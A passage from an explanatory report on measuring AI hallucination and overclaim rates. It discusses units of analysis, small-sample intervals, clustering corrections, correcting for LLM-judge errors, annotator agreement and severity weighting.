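| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four put the three systems in the same order, so the ranking looks fairly secure, but the size of the gaps is less certain. GPT-5 was more lenient than the annotator with Luna, another OpenAI model, and harsher with the other two, which almost doubled the difference between Luna and Gemini. This could be bias towards a related model or chance in a small sample. Such bias can't explain the ranking, since Google's and Anthropic's models also gave Luna the best score. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as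 the judge, even Luna's average would be close to 3, so a headline such as "93% of conclusions are smoothed" depends heavily on which model is the judge.

### The opposite error

SmoothScore penalises conclusions that are too strong but not conclusions that are too weak. Luna's original report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones recommended flexible protection of existing knowledge over permanently freezing parts of the model. This scored 4 because some cited studies had found that freezing works. When given full documents and instructions, Luna wrote that either method could be used, which scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues consider the central message unchanged, but the new version no longer recommends one method over the other. The evidence may not support a recommendation, but a system could also lower its score by avoiding recommendations altogether. The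 researchers don't report whether the more careful reports answered the questions as well as the originals.

In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) describe a system that graded evidence more cautiously than people did. They collected 96 conclusions from 16 small sets of research papers, and people labelled the support for 61 as moderate and for 35 as weak. The CalBrief system uses a language model to extract the evidence and fixed rules to grade its strength. It rated only 2 of the 61 moderate conclusions as moderate and downgraded the other 59, including 21 to "insufficient evidence".

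Under the rules, conclusions were often marked down because the papers lacked further evidence, such as a test in real use, even when the conclusions made no claim about real use. Fu and colleagues point out that a limited claim can still be supported. For example, "In this trial, 9% of those given the drug reported headaches" is a narrow claim, but the trial fully supports it.

Language models did much better when the researchers asked them only to grade the conclusions. The best, Kimi-K2.6, agreed with the human labels 69% of the time, only slightly more than the 64% it would have scored by calling every conclusion moderate. However, Kimi was much better at recognising the weak ones.

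The choice of labels had a large effect on scores. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash could answer only "moderate" or "weak", they averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" as options cut the average to 0.22. CalBrief scored 0.04. The extra labels therefore account for about 63% of the gap between direct grading and CalBrief, and CalBrief's own procedure accounts for most of the rest.

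Some of that drop comes from the scoring. The human labels never included "uncertain", so a model that used it was always marked wrong. When Fu and colleagues counted both extra labels as "weak", Claude's best score rose to 0.65, compared with 0.56 when it had only two labels. Claude's use of "uncertain" therefore seems to have helped identify weak conclusions. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash also became more cautious, but their grading did not improve.

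## How hallucination rates are estimated and how far they can be compared

In the CalBrief study, three models' scores more than halved when the researchers added two labels to the grading scheme, although the models and evidence stayed the same. Hallucination rates are just as sensitive to method. Researchers choose which tools, questions and documents to test, what to count as one item (the unit of analysis), what to compare it with, who labels it, and how to report uncertainty. The table shows the first four choices for six studies.

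| Rate | Study | What the researchers tested | Unit of analysis | Standard of comparison | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% to 19% | Medical codes | Three models, without a search step | A code | The current US catalogue | Nobody; a lookup settles it |
| 17% | Browser summaries | Three browsers, political news | A sentence | The article | GPT-5.5 |
| 30% | Newsroom test | Three tools, five questions about TikTok | A whole answer | The uploaded documents | One researcher |
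| 45% | BBC and EBU | Four assistants, 30 news questions | A whole answer | Journalists' criteria, including sourcing and context | Journalists at 22 broadcasters |
| 73% | Science summaries | LLaMA 3.3, 100 medical abstracts | A summary paired with its abstract | The abstract's wording | Two experts |
| 93% | Research reports | Gemini Deep Research, 65 questions | A main conclusion | All the documents the report cites | GPT-5 |

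The 30%, 73% and 93% measure different things. The 30% is the share of answers in the newsroom test with at least one unsupported sentence. The 73% is the rise in the share of texts with a broad conclusion, so it doesn't cover wrong names and numbers. The 93% is the share of main conclusions that need at least a change in scope, comparison or confidence (a score of 3 or more). A threshold of 2 would raise Gemini's figure to 98%, and a threshold of 4 would lower it to 35%.

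The percentages also describe different selections of systems. The 30% covers all three newsroom tools, while the 73% and the 93% come from the worst systems in their respective studies. Peters and Chin-Yee's average over all ten models with the simple prompt is 27%. Singha Roy and colleagues' average over all seven systems on the same 65 questions is 54%.

None of the three percentages comes with its own margin of error. Hagar and colleagues call their findings "directional". Peters and Chin-Yee give intervals for odds ratios, and Singha Roy and colleagues give them for average scores.

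### Which questions get asked

In the newsroom test, one question in five asked ChatGPT and Gemini to compare the court ruling with the newspaper article, and both made errors every time. Without that question, their overall error rate would have been 25% instead of 40%. If half the questions had been like it, the rate would have been about 63%.

A margin of error only describes how much a rate might change with more questions of the same kind, and reporters may ask other kinds. The research-report study has a similar limit. Its questions all required combining many sources, so its rates don't apply to someone who asks a research agent for a single fact.

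### Sentences, conclusions and whole answers

Suppose 2% of a model's sentences are wrong and the errors fall independently of one another. The chance that a 20-sentence answer contains at least one error is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

The same model therefore has an error rate of 2% per sentence and 33% per answer. If its answers were 40 sentences long, 55% of them would contain an error, even though its sentences were no less reliable.

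Errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of answers that contain any. A hundred 20-sentence answers with a 2% error rate per sentence contain 40 errors, but if each faulty answer has three, only about 13 answers are faulty. In the newsroom test, 36 errors fell in just 12 of the 40 answers. If they had been spread at random, about 24 answers would have contained at least one.

A system can look much worse when errors are counted per report instead of per conclusion. Luna, one of the two best research systems, averaged 6.8 main conclusions per report on the 65 questions, and 29% of those conclusions were smoothed. If the smoothed conclusions were scattered at random, about 90% of Luna's reports would contain at least one. If they were clustered in fewer reports, that share would be lower, but probably still far above 29%.

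A rate per answer is useful for finding out how often answers need correcting, but a rate per sentence or claim is better for comparing systems that write at different lengths.

### Small samples

Researchers often express uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated with a method that should capture the true rate in 95 of every 100 samples. The usual method assumes that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results and found that its intervals were too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 questions, its "95%" intervals captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model makes no errors in 20 answers, the method gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though 20 answers are too few to prove that the model never fails.

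Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0% to 16% for no errors in 20 answers, and 18% to 45% for the newsroom test's 12 faulty answers out of 40.

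The intervals for individual tools are wider. NotebookLM had 2 faulty answers out of 15, which gives a Wilson interval of 4% to 38%. The usual method would put the lower limit at −4%, which is impossible. The other two tools had 10 faulty answers out of 25, with an interval of 23% to 59%.

Fisher's exact test checks whether a gap this large could easily arise by chance. If the 12 faulty answers were distributed at random among the 40, NotebookLM's 15 would include two or fewer of them about 7% of the time. They would include seven or more, which is at least as unusual in the other direction, about 8% of the time. The p-value is the total, about 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

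Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is too cautious with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian calculation. It treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at first, then adjusts those probabilities using the observed counts. For the newsroom test, this gives a probability of about 96% that NotebookLM's true rate is lower than the other tools' combined rate. That sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.15, partly because it considers a difference in only one direction. The evidence favours NotebookLM, but the size of its advantage remains very uncertain.

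Comparing more systems makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. Seven systems form 21 pairs, so a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about one false difference on average even if all seven were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, adjusts for every pair, including those that researchers might not report.

### Claims from the same report

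All these calculations treat items as independent, but claims in the same report share a topic, sources and a writing style. If one claim is smoothed, the next is more likely to be smoothed too, so a second claim from the same report adds less information than a claim from a new report would.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish for measuring this loss. The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective sample size:

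$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here m is the average number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same report. Sonnet 5 made 435 claims in 65 reports, or about 6.7 per report. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 5.7, or about 2.14, so the 435 claims carry as much information as about 203 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the correction as a "sliding scale". Every claim counts in full when the claims within a report are uncorrelated, but the whole report counts as a single observation when they are perfectly correlated. The table applies this correction to Sonnet's rate of 60%.

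| Correlation within reports | Equivalent independent claims | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 435 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.1 | 277 | ±5.8 points |
| 0.2 | 203 | ±6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 113 | ±9.0 points |
| 1 | 65 | ±11.9 points |

A correlation of 0.2 is a plausible assumption. Singha Roy and colleagues' intervals for average scores are wider than they would be if claims were independent, so they seem to allow for clustering. Their widths imply a correlation of about 0.1 for Sonnet 5 and 0.3 for QUEST.

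The newsroom test also has clusters, because each of its five questions received eight answers. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the 40 answers carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval around 30% widens from 18–45% to roughly 14–54%. The wider interval is only a guide. GYROval notes that standard corrections for clustering become unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters, and the newsroom test has five. Three of the four sets of questions in the research-report study are also below that threshold, with between 17 and 25 questions each.

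Many published error bars are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%. If a standard error is understated by 50%, the margin of error should be twice as wide as reported.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An LLM judge can miss real overclaims and flag sound claims. A larger sample won't fix this, because the judge will keep making the same kinds of mistakes. However, researchers can estimate the true rate of overclaims if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

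Let π be the true share of claims that are overclaims. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of overclaims that it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of sound claims that it passes. The observed rate p combines correctly flagged overclaims with wrongly flagged sound claims:

$$p = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi) = (Se + Sp - 1)\pi + (1 - Sp)$$

Subtracting 1 − Sp from both sides and dividing by Se + Sp − 1 gives the true rate:

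$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. If it flags 30% of claims, the true hallucination rate is (0.3 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or about 29%. If it flags 12%, the true rate is only about 3%. The table shows why, using 1,000 claims in each case.

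| | Judge flags 30% | Judge flags 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Real overclaims | 286 | 29 |
| Overclaims the judge flags (80%) | 229 | 23 |
| Sound claims the judge flags (10%) | 71 | 97 |
| Total flagged | 300 | 120 |

At an observed rate of 30%, the false alarms largely offset the missed overclaims. At an observed rate of 12%, four in five flags are false alarms. With this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above a third. For example, a true rate of 60% would appear as 52%.

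Specificity matters most when errors are rare, because many more sound claims could be flagged by mistake. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines using a language model to search the news for an event that occurs on one day in 1,000. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, about ten of every eleven alerts will be false.

In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) show how such false alarms can make a good system look bad. They simulated a perfect diagnostic program and graded it against labels that a language model had taken from radiology reports. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, the program appeared to detect only about 53% of cases. In a group of 1,000 patients, the labels would count 190 cases, of which 90 were false, and the program would appear to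 miss those 90 because it correctly ignored them. The paper's abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic both support 90%.

### What the research-report rates would need

A human annotator confirmed 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had flagged as smoothed in the research-report study. Multiplying Gemini's 93% by 0.62 gives 58%, but this leaves out any smoothed claims that GPT-5 passed. Correcting the rate also requires the share of passed claims that the annotator would have flagged, which Singha Roy and colleagues don't report. The table shows how much the corrected rate depends on that share.

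| System | Flagged by GPT-5 | True rate if it missed none | If 10% of passed claims were smoothed | If 30% were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 5.6 | 29% | 18% | 25% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 60% | 37% | 41% | 49% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

The missing figure hardly affects the estimate for Gemini, because GPT-5 passed so few of Gemini's claims, but it could more than double the estimate for Luna. The gap between the two systems could be 40 points or 21, depending on that figure.

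The calculation also assumes that the 62% applies equally to every system, which is unlikely. The confirmed share depends on how common overclaims are, as well as on the judge. With a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, 89% of flags are correct when half of all claims are overclaims, but only 47% are when a tenth are. GPT-5 also scored Luna more leniently, and Gemini more harshly, than the annotator did. A sound correction would need separate human labels for each system, including labels for claims that GPT-5 passed.

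### Combining human labels with a judge's labels

Researchers normally measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, which is a sample of claims that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from this step. In the notation above, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

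$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of claims the judge has labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound claims and overclaims in the calibration set. Labelling more claims with the judge shrinks only the first term.

Suppose researchers calibrate the same judge on 100 overclaims and 100 sound claims, then run it on a very large test set. If it flags 30% of the test claims, the corrected rate is 29%, with an interval of about 22% to 35%. If it flags 12%, the corrected rate is 3%, with an interval of about 0% to 11%. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen claims without using the judge, the margin of error would be slightly smaller in the first case and less than a third as large in the second.

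This correction is worth using only if the judge is quite accurate. Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge equally good at recognising overclaims and other claims must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on the human labels alone. If only a tenth of claims are overclaims, it must be right about 93% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbots was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier task.

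Prediction-powered inference is a different method that starts from the human labels. Suppose people flag 24% of a random sample of 200 claims and the judge flags 31% of the same sample. The judge was 7 points too high there. If it then flags 30% of 5,000 other claims, the estimate is 30% minus 7 points, or 23%. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all other claims} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

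With λ at 1, this gives the same 23%. If the judge is little better than chance, PPI++ sets λ near zero and uses almost only the human labels. A poor judge therefore harms the estimate less than it would with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in that case divides by a number close to zero.

Which method is better depends on how researchers choose the calibration set. If they deliberately fill half of it with overclaims to study the judge's mistakes, the Rogan–Gladen estimator still works as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the test set. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased in this case because it requires a representative calibration set.

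The Rogan–Gladen estimator can fail when researchers measure the judge's accuracy on one system and apply the result to another. Suppose 20% of system A's claims are overclaims and 15% of system B's are. The judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both, but its specificity is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, perhaps because B has a more assertive style. The judge flags 24% of A's claims and 29% of B's. If researchers correct both rates with A's sensitivity and specificity, they get the correct 20% for A but 27% for B. B is the better system, but it appears 5 points worse than A before the correction and 7 points worse after it.

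Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. On Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than chance), the judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on the other's. One comparison that used the same correction for both models confidently ranked the models in the wrong order. Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model before sharing a correction, which requires some of the human labour that sharing was meant to save.

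*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often comments from different peer reviewers were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the correction would lower an observed rate of 5% to about 2%. To calculate intervals, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers to account for clustering, and varied the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the same time. They acknowledge that the method assumes the judge was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs.

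### When people disagree

Corrections of this kind treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree. The simplest measure, the share of items on which two annotators agree, can be misleading. If each flags 10% of sentences at random, they will agree on 82% of sentences by chance, mostly because both pass so many. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

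The same level of agreement is less impressive when both annotators flag few sentences, because they would agree on most sentences by chance. If the two annotators agree on 90% of sentences and each flags 10%, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If each flags half, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80.

Singha Roy and colleagues' two annotators had a kappa of 0.62 on whether a claim was materially smoothed. If each flagged about half of the claims, they disagreed on nearly one in five. A judge can't be expected to match both annotators, and its measured sensitivity will depend on whose labels the researchers use.

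Annotators usually agree more easily about invented facts, because they can often settle the question by looking it up. When a model describes something that happens in 9% of cases as happening "often", each annotator has to decide how much exaggeration counts as an error. They may also disagree about whether a reader would supply the missing caveat.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, offers indirect evidence. Three people classified errors in models' answers by type and rated their severity from 0 to 4. Kappa was 0.83 for type and about 0.65 for severity. These are different versions of kappa, and severity isn't the same as interpretation, but the gap is consistent with people agreeing more readily on the type of an error than on its extent. The LLM judges agreed with one another less, at 0.29 to 0.37, and overstated severity more often. In a manual check of answers scored 2, a moderate error,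 about a third of the LLM judges' scores were too severe, compared with 14% of the human raters' scores.

Labellers can agree closely even when a study doesn't measure the right thing. Peters and Chin-Yee's labellers agreed well, partly because the definition they applied depends on grammar, and people can agree that a sentence is in the present tense without agreeing that it overstates the evidence.

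### Counting severity

A hallucination rate gives the same weight to a trivial slip and a distortion that could ruin a news story. One solution is to weight errors by severity. The newsroom test's totals imply 13 mild, 18 moderate and 5 alarming errors. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the alarming errors make up 23% of the weighted total. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, they make up 43%. The weights reflect how much harm each kind of error does, so a hospital and a search engine could reasonably choose different ones.

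Wang instead measures how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe, borrowing a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

$$\log_{10} N = a - bM$$

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least M, a reflects the total number of errors, and b is the slope. Each extra point of severity makes errors rarer by a factor of 10 to the power b. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of their answers, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12. Among their more serious errors, each extra point made errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. DeepSeek's errors were therefore more likely to be very serious, even though the two models had the same error rate.

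When LLM judges scored the answers, 31 of the study's 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. Wang's headline figure of 85 pairs, based on human scores, is harder to interpret because people rated answers from only 15 of the 21 models, which form 105 pairs. The slope is also sensitive to how severity is divided. Merging the nine levels into five almost completely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation with the original ranking was 0.16). A count of errors at each level is less elegant but easier to check, and readers can apply their own weights.

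### What to report with a rate

A published hallucination rate should come with enough detail for readers to judge what it measures:

- The tools and versions, the dates, the full prompts, and how the researchers chose the questions and sources.
- The unit of analysis, the raw counts, and the typical length of an answer.
- The standard of comparison and the threshold for an error, with the number of errors at each level of severity.
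- Who labelled the items, whether they knew which system had produced them, and how well they agreed.
- For an LLM judge, its sensitivity and specificity for each system, and the number of human labels behind them.
- An interval that allows for clustering and for the judge's mistakes, and the number of comparisons the researchers made.

A short summary of the newsroom test could read: "In July and August 2025, three tools gave 40 answers to five questions about one legal dispute. One annotator found at least one unsupported statement in 12 of them (30%). The 95% interval is 18% to 45% if the answers are independent, and about 14% to 54% if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.2."
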